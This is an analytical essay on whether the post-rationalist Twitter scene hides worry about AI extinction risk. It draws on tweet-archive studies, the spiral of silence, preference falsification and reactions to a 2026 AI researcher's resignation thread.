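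Reading what people wrote about one idea over several years avoids some of these problems. xiq and Alexandre Variengien first tried to find stories of this kind by using software to group tweets with similar meanings. The groups were too vague, more like "tweets about food" than an account of somebody learning to cook. The two then asked Google's Gemini 3 to find narrower stories within each group, but it invented references and took jokes too seriously.

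They had more success starting from single tweets, as xiq explains in *deriving strands of discourse from a single tweet*, a lab note from December 2025. They looked for tweets that other people had quoted often, and measured how quickly the quoting died down. A tweet that people still quote a year later has probably become part of how they think, whereas one they quote for only two days may just be news. For each chosen tweet, they gathered the full thread and the tweets quoting it, then searched by meaning for related tweets that had no link to it and collected their threads and quotes too. This search is especially useful for finding what people were saying before the original tweet.

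Their worked example is a hand-drawn map from 2023 by someone they call Rich, almost certainly Richard D. Bartlett. According to Second Renaissance's *Microsolidarity*, Bartlett proposed small mutual-aid groups under the name "microsolidarity" in 2018. Rich plots gatherings by how many people attend and how long they last. An evening with a few friends would go in one corner, and a neighbourhood where a large group of friends lives permanently in the opposite one. He wanted community builders to move gradually towards that second corner instead of running ever more camps.

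People in the scene liked the map. They marked their own events on it, suggested missing dimensions such as depth, and quoted it when they announced new projects. Variengien found that the map was part of a longer story. People talked vaguely about changing society during the pandemic, then began to hold events in person, and eventually some of them founded neighbourhoods.

In the same thread, Rich says that what he calls apocalyptic thinking comes from psychological pain, and that the cure for the pain is good company. Variengien takes this as a reply to effective altruists, who try to save humanity from its own technology by working on the largest possible scale from the start. Rich considers it a "mega problem" to attempt large projects without experience of small ones.

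The remark, as Variengien quotes it, doesn't mention AI. People in the scene could also have been thinking of the pandemic or climate change during those years. The connection with effective altruism is Variengien's interpretation. If we apply the remark to AI, it has the same weakness as Valentine's trauma theory, because a lonely person's fears may still be correct.

Rich could well be right about the distress, and Alterman's burnout fits his view. But good company doesn't always distract people from AI existential risk, as the discussions of it at Vibecamp showed.

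Most people who quoted the thread were using the map to talk about their events, so their quotes don't show whether they agreed with Rich's remark. Someone who expects AI to kill everyone might still plan a co-living house. Readers who disagreed with Rich may have said nothing. To learn how many people shared his view, a researcher would need to read the replies for comments on that point, and might find only a handful.

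### The scene's most quoted tweets

xiq and Variengien then applied their method to the 100 tweets that contributors had quoted most. xiq, in *discovering the postrat canon in the community archive*, lists the rough themes that emerged, which include inner work, community building, materialist explanations of magic, and attempts to steer the scene itself. AI risk isn't among them.

This is weak evidence that post-rationalists don't care about AI risk, because xiq didn't claim the list was complete and was surprised to find nothing about jhanas, which had made the list of new words. christineist's list of the scene's shared references does include "X risk". To select the stories, a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored each one partly on whether it contained ideas or projects useful to somebody, so a long conversation about dread would have scored badly. Of the 35 stories it rated above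 eight out of ten, 18 started from tweets by one prolific person, Visakan Veerasamy.

The archive also lacked several accounts that xiq considers important, including those of Aella, Rao and roon. Any count based on the uploaded accounts would omit these three, whose views on AI are among the easiest to document.

### A map of AI Twitter

An entrepreneur on a fellowship about AI and human reasoning instead mapped people who tweet about AI. The project started with about 50 hand-picked accounts known for serious discussion of AI and used data on who followed whom to find more. A language model scored how relevant each account's tweets were to AI, and the project removed organisations and anyone with more than 300,000 followers. For the top 740 or so accounts, it collected about 400,000 tweets posted since March 2023.

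A language model summarised each person's views, and software grouped the summaries into five camps, none of which is post-rationalist. The first thinks good institutions and engineering can make AGI safe. The second expects superintelligence to kill everyone by default. The third wants to scale AI up as fast as possible, and the fourth wants everyone to have open access to it. The fifth doubts that current methods will lead to AGI and cares more about present harms.

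The method would probably have missed post-rationalists even if they had plenty to say about AI. For example, a TPOT regular's last thousand tweets might include 700 about friends, dating and meditation, and 30 about AI, several of them expressing fear. The project might never find this account, because few AI specialists would follow it. If it did, it would probably remove the account for its low relevance score.

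Post-rationalists who tweet mostly about AI could be included, but the software would then sort them by opinion. Someone with Aella's fears would go into the second camp and someone with Rao's doubts probably into the fifth, and nothing would show that they belonged to the same scene. People with doom fatigue would be the hardest to find, because many of them have stopped tweeting about AI.

### Who is missing from the archive

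The Community Archive avoids this problem because nobody has to tweet about AI to join. But all its contributors are volunteers, and the organisers sought out some of them. In *Upload to the Community Archive!*, xiq describes personally contacting "old school and central accounts" and walking them through the process. Shehata explains in *Twitter shut off API access; users are now volunteering their data* that the first contributors wanted to build tools with the data or learn about themselves and their communities. Such people are probably more technical than the average member of the scene.

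Contributors to the Community Archive may also be more relaxed about AI. The archive's privacy policy warns them that other people may use their tweets to train language models, which gives anyone who hates AI art or thinks AI companies will get everyone killed a reason to refuse. Some people who worry about AI do support the project, however. Its backers include Beth Barnes of METR, according to the archive's fundraising page, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which also helped pay for Aella's bootcamp.

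People who closed their accounts before the project began aren't in the archive either. According to Twitter's notes, an uploaded history reflects the account at the time its owner requested the file, so it omits tweets already deleted by then. If some people predicted disaster in 2023 and later deleted the predictions out of embarrassment, the archive would make the scene look calmer than it was. It would also miss anyone who left Twitter because they were tired of the subject.

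Most of the posts in the published snapshot are also too old to show what people think now. About 71% were posted between January 2020 and June 2024. The snapshot can't show how post-rationalists reacted to the warnings that AI company employees posted on X in September 2026. Those warnings set off what Axios' *Elon Musk's X is the AI community group chat* (2026) calls a "ferocious news cycle", in which one Anthropic employee put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%.

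Reading millions of tweets requires software, and software has trouble with the scene's jokes. Gemini 3 had this trouble, and GPT-5 had a similar problem in a companion project to the map of AI Twitter. The project used GPT-5 to extract opinions from posts on two other social networks, and it sometimes took a sarcastic post to mean the opposite of what its writer intended. TPOT's posts are even harder to interpret because they mix jokes with sincerity. Someone who writes that they look forward to becoming paperclips could be frightened, making fun of frightened people, or both. Newer models may be better at this, but people who know the scene would still have to check the results.

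### Comparing likes with posts

The archive records likes as well as tweets, so it would still allow a more informative study than a keyword count. Someone who never tweets about extinction might regularly like other people's worried tweets about it, since liking takes less effort than writing and attracts less attention.

Likes were not private for most of the period, though. X hid them from other users only in June 2024, according to Fortune's *Elon Musk’s X will no longer let you see who ‘liked’ your* (2024). Social Media Today quotes an X engineer, Haofei Wang, who said that public likes had discouraged many people from liking "edgy" content. A study of earlier likes would therefore compare a conspicuous public act with a less conspicuous one. It could work like this:

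1. Choose contributors who uploaded their likes and who tweeted about AI at least occasionally. The researchers would need the live archive, because the published snapshot has no table of likes.
2. Collect the tweets about AI that each person wrote or liked, using only tweets from before June 2024. Twitter's files don't record when someone liked a tweet, but researchers can work out when the tweet itself appeared.
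3. Ask people from the scene to label a sample as worried about extinction, worried about something else, cheerful, joking or unclear. They shouldn't know whether a contributor wrote a tweet or only liked it. A language model could label the rest if it agreed with them often enough.
4. For each person, work out what share of the AI tweets they wrote were worried, and do the same for those they liked. Averaging across people would stop the most prolific from dominating.

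Suppose a contributor wrote 50 tweets about AI, two of which expressed worry, and liked 200 others, 40 of which expressed worry. The worried share is 4% of the tweets they wrote and 20% of the tweets they liked. Shares are more useful than counts here because people like more tweets than they write, and the archive of March 2025 had twice as many likes as tweets.

A gap like this could have causes other than preference falsification. People like a friend's tweet out of kindness, and they can only like tweets that X shows them. Some joke about everything they write but enjoy other people's serious tweets. The researchers could test for this habit by repeating the comparison with another grave subject, such as illness. An equally wide gap would suggest that the contributors are reluctant to write seriously in general. A much wider gap for AI would suggest preference falsification, though people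 who are careful about their public likes could hide their fears without producing a gap.

Twitter's Circle feature let people post to a small chosen audience, and alice found that the archive had exposed some of these posts, which aren't labeled as private. The study should leave them out because their writers never agreed to publish them, even though they might reveal a good deal about what people say only to friends. The researchers could check whether each suspect tweet is publicly visible on X, which xiq estimated in March 2025 would take about 90 hours. That would be better than dropping every tweet from the Circle period. Twitter began testing the feature in May 2022 and closed it in October 2023, so the researchers would lose tweets from the release of ChatGPT and most of the following year.

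The study would be small. If 100 contributors qualified and 40 of them liked mostly worried tweets, the margin of error would be about ten percentage points even if they were a random sample of the scene, which they aren't. The researchers could also ask all 334 contributors for their p(doom) in a short questionnaire. If respondents who liked more worried tweets also gave higher estimates, likes would be a reasonable guide to the views of those who didn't reply.

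## How norms about anxiety and earnestness affect which views are heard

If people in TPOT turned out to like worried tweets about AI much more often than they write them, one possible reason would be that people lose standing in the scene when they seem anxious about AI or discuss it seriously. Worried people would then express less worry than they feel, or express it as a joke, and anyone who judged the scene by its posts would underestimate how worried people are.

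This hypothesis makes two claims, and either could be true without the other. The scene might disapprove of visible anxiety without stopping anyone from showing it, and worried people might keep quiet for other reasons, such as having nothing new to say.

### What members have written about the norms

A TPOT handbook by christineist describes the scene as "relatively drama-resistant" and says that negativity, criticism and complaints about bad behaviour "can get thrown out". No known guide to TPOT tells people not to worry about AI, and this passage comes closest. The handbook also recommends approaching criticism with curiosity, and an attached note adds that people can mute keywords to avoid unwanted news or topics. If enough readers muted "doom", a frightened post could get little attention without anyone having disagreed with it.

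The passage is mainly about quarrels between members, though, which are different from forecasts about technology. Newcomers might reasonably disagree about whether a post about extinction counts as negativity.

Sarah Perry's maxim, that it is better to be interesting and wrong than right and boring, is more relevant to arguments about AI. The New Atlantis reports it second-hand from a person familiar with the movement, who thought it might be the movement's defining maxim, so it is unclear how many people try to live by it. The maxim leaves room for fear, since a completely new way for AI to wreck the world would be interesting. But a familiar warning gets duller every time somebody repeats it, even if the evidence for it has improved. Many post-rationalists first met the extinction argument years ago on LessWrong, and someone who restates it to them now risks boring them. This is a poor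 way to treat warnings, since a warning doesn't have to be new to be right.

*Shitposting Hangover*, an essay by a member of the scene, gives the fullest account of how people there talk. Its writer describes "MPOT", or "My Part of Twitter", which clearly overlaps with TPOT. The essay's ideal is a place for "Friendly Ambitious Nerds", a favourite phrase of Visakan Veerasamy, whose tweets turned up often in the archive.

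According to the essay, earnestness has always competed with "illegibility", writing so that unfriendly strangers won't understand. The writer distinguishes a message's clarity (how much of it is signal rather than noise) from its directness (how few steps a reader needs to decode it). An illegible post can be clear without being direct. For example, someone might respond to the release of a powerful new model by posting only the well-known cartoon of a dog sitting calmly in a burning room. The poster's friends would understand the message, but a stranger couldn't quote the poster as having predicted the end of the world.

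The writer thinks shitposting, or posting jokes and nonsense on purpose, has gradually replaced this. At its best, it lets people try out ideas they aren't sure they believe. But people who joined during the pandemic wanted followers, and edgy jokes were the easiest way to get them. Others saw the jokes getting attention and copied them. The writer says that "it does not pay to be nuanced" and that Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter made things worse.

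The writer also says that people who are unhappy with the scene have little reason to complain openly, and that "very different discussions happen on alts & in DMs" (secondary accounts and private messages). This is the best evidence that TPOT's public posts misrepresent what its members think. But the unhappiness is with the scene itself, and the essay never mentions AI risk. The essay is also one person's impression, written openly to persuade people to post differently.

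### What people may be earnest about

Post-rationalists are often earnest, so any norm against earnestness in general must be weak. In a handbook, Christineist tells newcomers that they can make real friends and find romantic partners. Vogel, as The New Atlantis calls him, is a pastor's son who used to run a rationalist reading group. He tweets sincere meditations on spiritual reality alongside his in-jokes. *Shitposting Hangover* ends with the hope that people will earnestly discuss their dreams and help one another with their troubles.

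A norm that welcomes talk about personal troubles but not alarm about the world would fit better than a norm against anxiety in general. Mental health was one of the five most common topics in the Community Archive, so people there evidently do talk about distress. Roon made the same distinction in advising people to be anxious about parents and wives instead of AGI.

Drawing the line there is understandable. Readers can comfort a friend who posts that she has been crying about her father, but they can't do much for her if she posts that everyone may be dead in five years. She has also told them that they are in danger, and some will find this an imposition even if they think she is right.

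Even the narrower norm has exceptions. People discussed AI existential risk at Vibecamp, and Aella is still one of the scene's best-known figures although she talks openly about grieving in advance. Her example may not help a newcomer, however. Someone with a large following can annoy people without much consequence, but a person with 80 followers who does so may lose the few friends they have made.

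The scene is also open to some pessimism. Burton wrote in 2023 that a kind of "techno-apocalypticism" was replacing the rationalists' optimism. She meant a feeling that civilisation had reached the limits of its progress and needed to recover a sense of wonder, which is very different from expecting AI to kill everyone. But if people can say that civilisation is exhausted without losing friends, they can presumably say some frightening things about AI too.

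### How a worried scene could look calm

Suppose the scene has 100 people and 40 of them are worried about AI. If everyone were equally likely to post, about 40% of the people posting about AI would be worried. There are at least four ways for readers to get a different impression:

1. Worried people leave, or never join. They may find the jokes tasteless or prefer a place where others share their concern.
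2. They stay but don't post about AI.
3. They post about it in jokes that they can disown, like the one about looking forward to becoming paperclips.
4. They post plainly, but calm or witty posts get more attention. Readers see the worried posts less often, and the writers may eventually give up.

If worried people are less likely to post, worry will look rarer than it is. In a hypothetical scene of 100 people, 40 are worried about AI existential risk. If 20% of the worried people and 60% of the others post, 8 of the 44 people posting are worried. That is about 18%, compared with 40% of the whole scene.

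The other mechanisms can produce the same 18%, as the table shows. All the figures are invented.

| What worried people do | How readers come to see about 18% | What an anonymous poll of members would find |
|---|---|---|
| Leave | 27 of the 40 go, so 13 of the remaining 73 are worried, and everyone is equally likely to post | 18% worried |
| Stay silent | 8 worried people and 36 others post | 40% worried |
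| Joke | 24 worried people and 36 others post, but 16 of the worried people joke and readers disregard them | 40% worried |
| Post plainly and get ignored | 24 worried people and 36 others post, but the others' posts get three times as many views each | 40% worried |

Someone scrolling through Twitter couldn't tell these situations apart, but a researcher could. An anonymous poll would reveal opinions that people keep to themselves or hide in jokes, but the researcher would have to look elsewhere for people who had left. Counting how many worried posts were written, rather than how often they were viewed, would show whether readers were overlooking them. To recognise the jokes, the researcher would need help from people who know the writers.

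Silence can also lead to more silence. Worried people who see that only 18% of posters share their concern may decide that they are unusual, and half of those still posting may stop. Then 4 of the 40 remaining posters, or 10%, are worried, so the worry looks even rarer although nobody has changed their mind about AI.

### Research on keeping quiet

The German pollster Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann described this process in 1974 as the "spiral of silence". In her theory, people dislike being isolated, so they keep track of which opinions seem to be gaining approval. Those who think their opinion is losing approval speak less, which makes it look less popular than it is.

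People's willingness to speak up seems to depend on whether they think others agree with them, but usually only slightly. Matthes and colleagues (2018), in *The “Spiral of Silence” Revisited*, combined 66 studies of this effect and found an average correlation of about 0.10, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. If half of a group felt supported and half of the group spoke up, a correlation of 0.10 would mean that 55% of those who felt supported spoke up, compared with 45% of the others.

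The example of 100 people assumed a much stronger effect. The difference between posting rates of 20% and 60% is equivalent to a correlation of about 0.39. If the correlation were 0.10 instead, and 44 people still posted, about 15 of them (34%) would be worried, not far below the true 40%. This assumes that every worried person felt outnumbered and nobody else did. An effect of ordinary size would therefore make TPOT look only slightly calmer than it is.

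The effect can be stronger among people who know each other. When participants discussed issues that affected them personally with family, friends or neighbours, the correlation in the meta-analysis was about 0.34. In the example, that would leave about 9 worried people among the 44 posters, or 21%. TPOT includes both friends and strangers, so it isn't clear which figure applies. Correlations may exaggerate the effect of disapproval, because confident people may both speak more and assume that others agree.

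One experiment helps explain why national polls might make little difference to the scene. In *Polls Versus Commenters*, Nekmat (2019) separately varied whether participants agreed with the public at large and whether they agreed with the commenters in an online forum. Agreement with the commenters affected whether participants expressed their opinions, but agreement with the public did not. If TPOT works the same way, a regular who learns that 73% of Americans are concerned about AI and human survival won't feel much freer to voice that concern, and replies from other regulars will matter more.

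The economist Timur Kuran introduced the term "preference falsification" in 1987 for publicly expressing a view one doesn't hold. A worried person who joins in mocking doomers is doing this, while one who posts nothing is only staying silent. Falsification misleads more people than silence does because it adds an apparent supporter to the other side. The falsifiers are misled too, since each sees only what the others say in public.

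Kuran's theory also explains how opinion can seem to change overnight. Suppose ten worried people differ in how many others must speak before they will. The first will speak whatever happens, the second once one other person has spoken, the third once two have, and so on. All ten end up speaking. But if the second person is slightly more timid and waits for two others, only the first speaks, and the group looks untroubled. The ten people are just as worried in both cases, so it is risky to assume that the members of a group that looks calm are not worried.

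Researchers can sometimes measure hidden opinions with a list experiment. In a TPOT version, half the participants would get a list of four harmless statements, such as "I have been to Vibecamp", and the other half would get the same list plus "I think AI could well kill everyone". Each person would report only how many statements they agree with, so nobody would have to reveal their answer about AI. If the first group agreed with 1.8 statements on average and the second with 2.2, that would suggest that about 40% of the second group agreed with the extra one.

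But list experiments need a lot of people. If all 334 contributors to the Community Archive took part and the number of statements they agreed with varied by about one from person to person, the margin of error would be roughly 21 percentage points, so the experiment could barely distinguish 40% from 18%. An ordinary anonymous questionnaire would be more precise, as long as people trusted it.

### Research on what spreads

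The fourth mechanism works only if readers reward calm and wit. Research on larger audiences mostly suggests that they reward strong feelings, including some unpleasant ones. In *Emotion Shapes the Diffusion of Moralized Content in Social Networks* (2017), William Brady and colleagues analysed more than half a million tweets about gun control, same-sex marriage and climate change. Each extra word that was both moral and emotional, such as "hate" or "shame", was associated with about 20% more retweets. Coxon's phrase "gambling with our lives" is similarly moral and emotional.

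Anxiety seems to help views spread. In *What Makes Online Content Viral?* (2012), Jonah Berger and Katherine Milkman studied almost 7,000 New York Times articles and found that readers were more likely to email an article if it evoked awe, anger or anxiety, and less likely if it was merely sad. They suggested that feelings which stir people up make them want to share, whereas sadness makes them withdraw. By this account, fresh alarm about AI should spread more easily than weary despair, which would make people with doom fatigue less likely to be heard.

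These two studies can't fully separate emotion from the news that caused it. Claire Robertson and colleagues avoided this problem in *Negativity Drives Online News Consumption* (2023) by using records from Upworthy, a website that had shown random groups of readers different headlines for the same story. Each negative word in a headline of average length raised the click rate by 2.3%. But words expressing fear slightly lowered it, so negativity doesn't always help a frightening headline.

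These studies don't show what post-rationalists reward. A small group can have unusual tastes, and someone who has seen a thousand frightening posts about AI may react differently from someone who has seen one. Attention is also different from respect. People often share a post to make fun of it, so its writer may reach a huge audience and lose standing as a result. The studies count retweets, emails and clicks, which don't show whether the writer's friends thought less of them.

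### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon's thread of September 2026 is a useful test because it was so serious. Coxon announced that he had resigned from Anthropic after three years of research there and at OpenAI, and accused both companies of racing towards superintelligence. He wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He didn't soften this with a joke, which would have been easy to disown, and he asked researchers at AI companies to demand different conditions. It was widely reported that he had left two months before he would have received his shares in the company, so he had apparently given up a good deal of money to be taken seriously.

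More than 100 million views followed within days. This refutes the strongest form of the hypothesis, that plain alarm can't get a hearing on X at all. In *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, Lambert (2026) attributed the reach partly to the fact that "fear sells". He also thought the public had become more willing to listen after a year of alarming incidents and breakthroughs.

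Timing probably mattered more than tone. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, compares Coxon with two people who had earlier resigned in a similarly serious tone. Jan Leike's post on leaving OpenAI in May 2024 got 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's on leaving Anthropic in February 2026 got about a million in two days. Tone can't explain why Coxon had about a hundred times as many views as Sharma. By September many Americans had turned against the industry for other reasons. In one poll, 77% worried that data centres would raise their electricity bills.

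Lichtenberg also mentions the "availability cascade", which Kuran developed with the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. People find a claim more plausible because they keep hearing it, and then repeat it themselves. This can happen with true claims as well as false ones, so the size of Coxon's audience is weak evidence of whether he was right. A cascade can also make agreement look more widespread than it is. If one reached TPOT, the people who kept quiet might be the ones who weren't worried.

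We can learn almost nothing about TPOT from the number of views. X had about 125 million daily users on mobile phones in January 2026, according to figures cited by Axios, and AI enthusiasts are a tiny part of its audience. If 10,000 people from the scene had each looked at the thread ten times, they would account for one view in a thousand, so the total would look much the same even if all of them had mocked it.

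Nobody seems to have published a collection of TPOT's reactions, so the most important part of the test is still to be done. A researcher could fairly easily collect everything the accounts in Alterman's *Orange TPOT* directory posted about AI in the month before the thread and the month after, then label the posts as in the proposed study of likes, with ridicule as an extra category. Using the directory would be better than searching for Coxon's name because it would include the people who said nothing.

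The most interesting accounts would be those that first posted plainly about extinction after the thread. The researcher could ask their owners privately whether they had been worried before. If many had been, and had waited until other people spoke, that would support the hypothesis. If most had become worried that week, Coxon or the news had changed their minds, and the scene's norms had little to do with it. People's memories of their earlier opinions are unreliable, so old private messages would be better evidence if anybody agreed to share them.

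Coxon does describe a gap between public and private opinion, but at AI companies. He writes that many executives and senior researchers choose their words in the press "to sound sensible" and that he hears them express fear in private. This is close to preference falsification, though toning down a fear is milder than denying it. It also shows that people can hide fear for reasons unrelated to a taste for jokes, such as an executive's concern about investors and regulators.

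Some of Coxon's colleagues then backed him in public. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, gave the estimate of more than 10% mentioned earlier, according to Fortune (2026). Another Anthropic researcher, Samuel Marks, wrote that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction. This looks like Kuran's example, in which one person speaks and others follow, although Hubinger had already been writing publicly about dangerous AI for years. The main change for him was the size of his audience.

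Other people reacted with impatience. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who has spent much of his career trying to build AGI, dismissed the affair as part of a media strategy by a network of doomers and effective altruists (*Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, 2026). He accepted that Coxon's fear seemed heartfelt but said Coxon had it before he joined either of the two companies. The software engineer Bryan Cantrill replied with an essay, *The contagion of fear*, which Willison (2026) recommended. Emily Forlini, who reports on AI for Fortune, complained that yet another doomsday post had left the public anxious and unsure what to do.

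None of these three has a known connection with TPOT, but their reactions resemble those we would expect from post-rationalists if the hypothesis were true. Many people find public alarm tiresome or suspect, so even widespread mockery from TPOT wouldn't show that the scene had a special norm. To show that, a researcher would need to compare TPOT accounts with those of a similar group, such as programmers who post about other subjects.

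### People who heard the arguments and disagreed

A simpler explanation for any shortage of worried posts is that people in the scene considered the extinction argument and rejected it. Many post-rationalists spent years among the people who developed the argument, so few audiences have had a better chance to consider it. Rao has rejected the argument at length, and roon has given reasons for putting the risk below 1%.

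People who have rejected an argument usually have no reason to keep bringing it up. People who don't believe in astrology, for example, seldom post about it, and we don't take their silence as a sign of secret belief. A scene full of people who had rejected the arguments for AI doom would post little about it, and its posts would accurately reflect its opinions.

An anonymous poll could help distinguish the two explanations. If people have rejected the argument, the poll should show about as much worry as their posts do. If they are holding back, it should show more, and the comparison of likes and posts might also show a gap. Asking people why they aren't worried would help too. Someone who has rejected the argument should be able to say which step they think fails, whereas someone who has only picked up the scene's mood may just say that they find doomers exhausting.

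But a norm can also change what people believe, and then the poll wouldn't detect it. Someone who joined TPOT in 2024 with no opinion about AI might see that only 18% of the people posting were worried and, since the posters seemed clever and well informed, conclude that there was probably little to worry about. She would then honestly tell a pollster that she wasn't worried. If enough newcomers did the same, the scene would eventually become as calm as it looked, even though 40% of its members had been worried at the start and nobody had answered their arguments.

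Some people may also discuss different subjects in different places. A post-rationalist might discuss AI risk on LessWrong and use Twitter to find friends. She would seem unconcerned to anyone who read only her tweets, even though nobody had silenced her and she hadn't dismissed the risk.

### The opposite pressure among rationalists

Rationalist spaces may reward alarm, just as TPOT may reward calm. The New Atlantis includes a screenshot of a 2020 Secular Solstice held over Zoom, where a speaker praised "the virtue of darkness", meaning the willingness to face reality at its harshest. Among people who admire this, expecting extinction can seem brave, while saying that things will probably be fine can seem to show a lack of courage. Richard Ngo describes a similar reward when he complains that people in AI safety feel virtuous when they persuade others to take AGI seriously.

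The evidence for this pressure is no better than the evidence for TPOT's. Rationalists say they want the truth regardless of how anyone feels about it, which ought to protect people who are calmer than the norm. LessWrong users also had a long and fairly serious discussion of Valentine's proposal to reconsider in 2028. But Valentine was a longstanding member, and a stranger making the same proposal might have had a cooler reception.

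Even a moderate pressure could make the two communities look very different. If the same 100 people, 40 of them worried, had the reverse rates of posting, 60% of the worried people would post and only 20% of the rest. Then 24 of the 36 people posting would be worried, or 67%, compared with 18% before. Someone who moved from a forum like this to one like the imagined TPOT might feel that they had escaped a panic, while someone who moved the other way might think they had finally found people who understood the danger. In this example both would be wrong, because the members of the two forums are equally worried.
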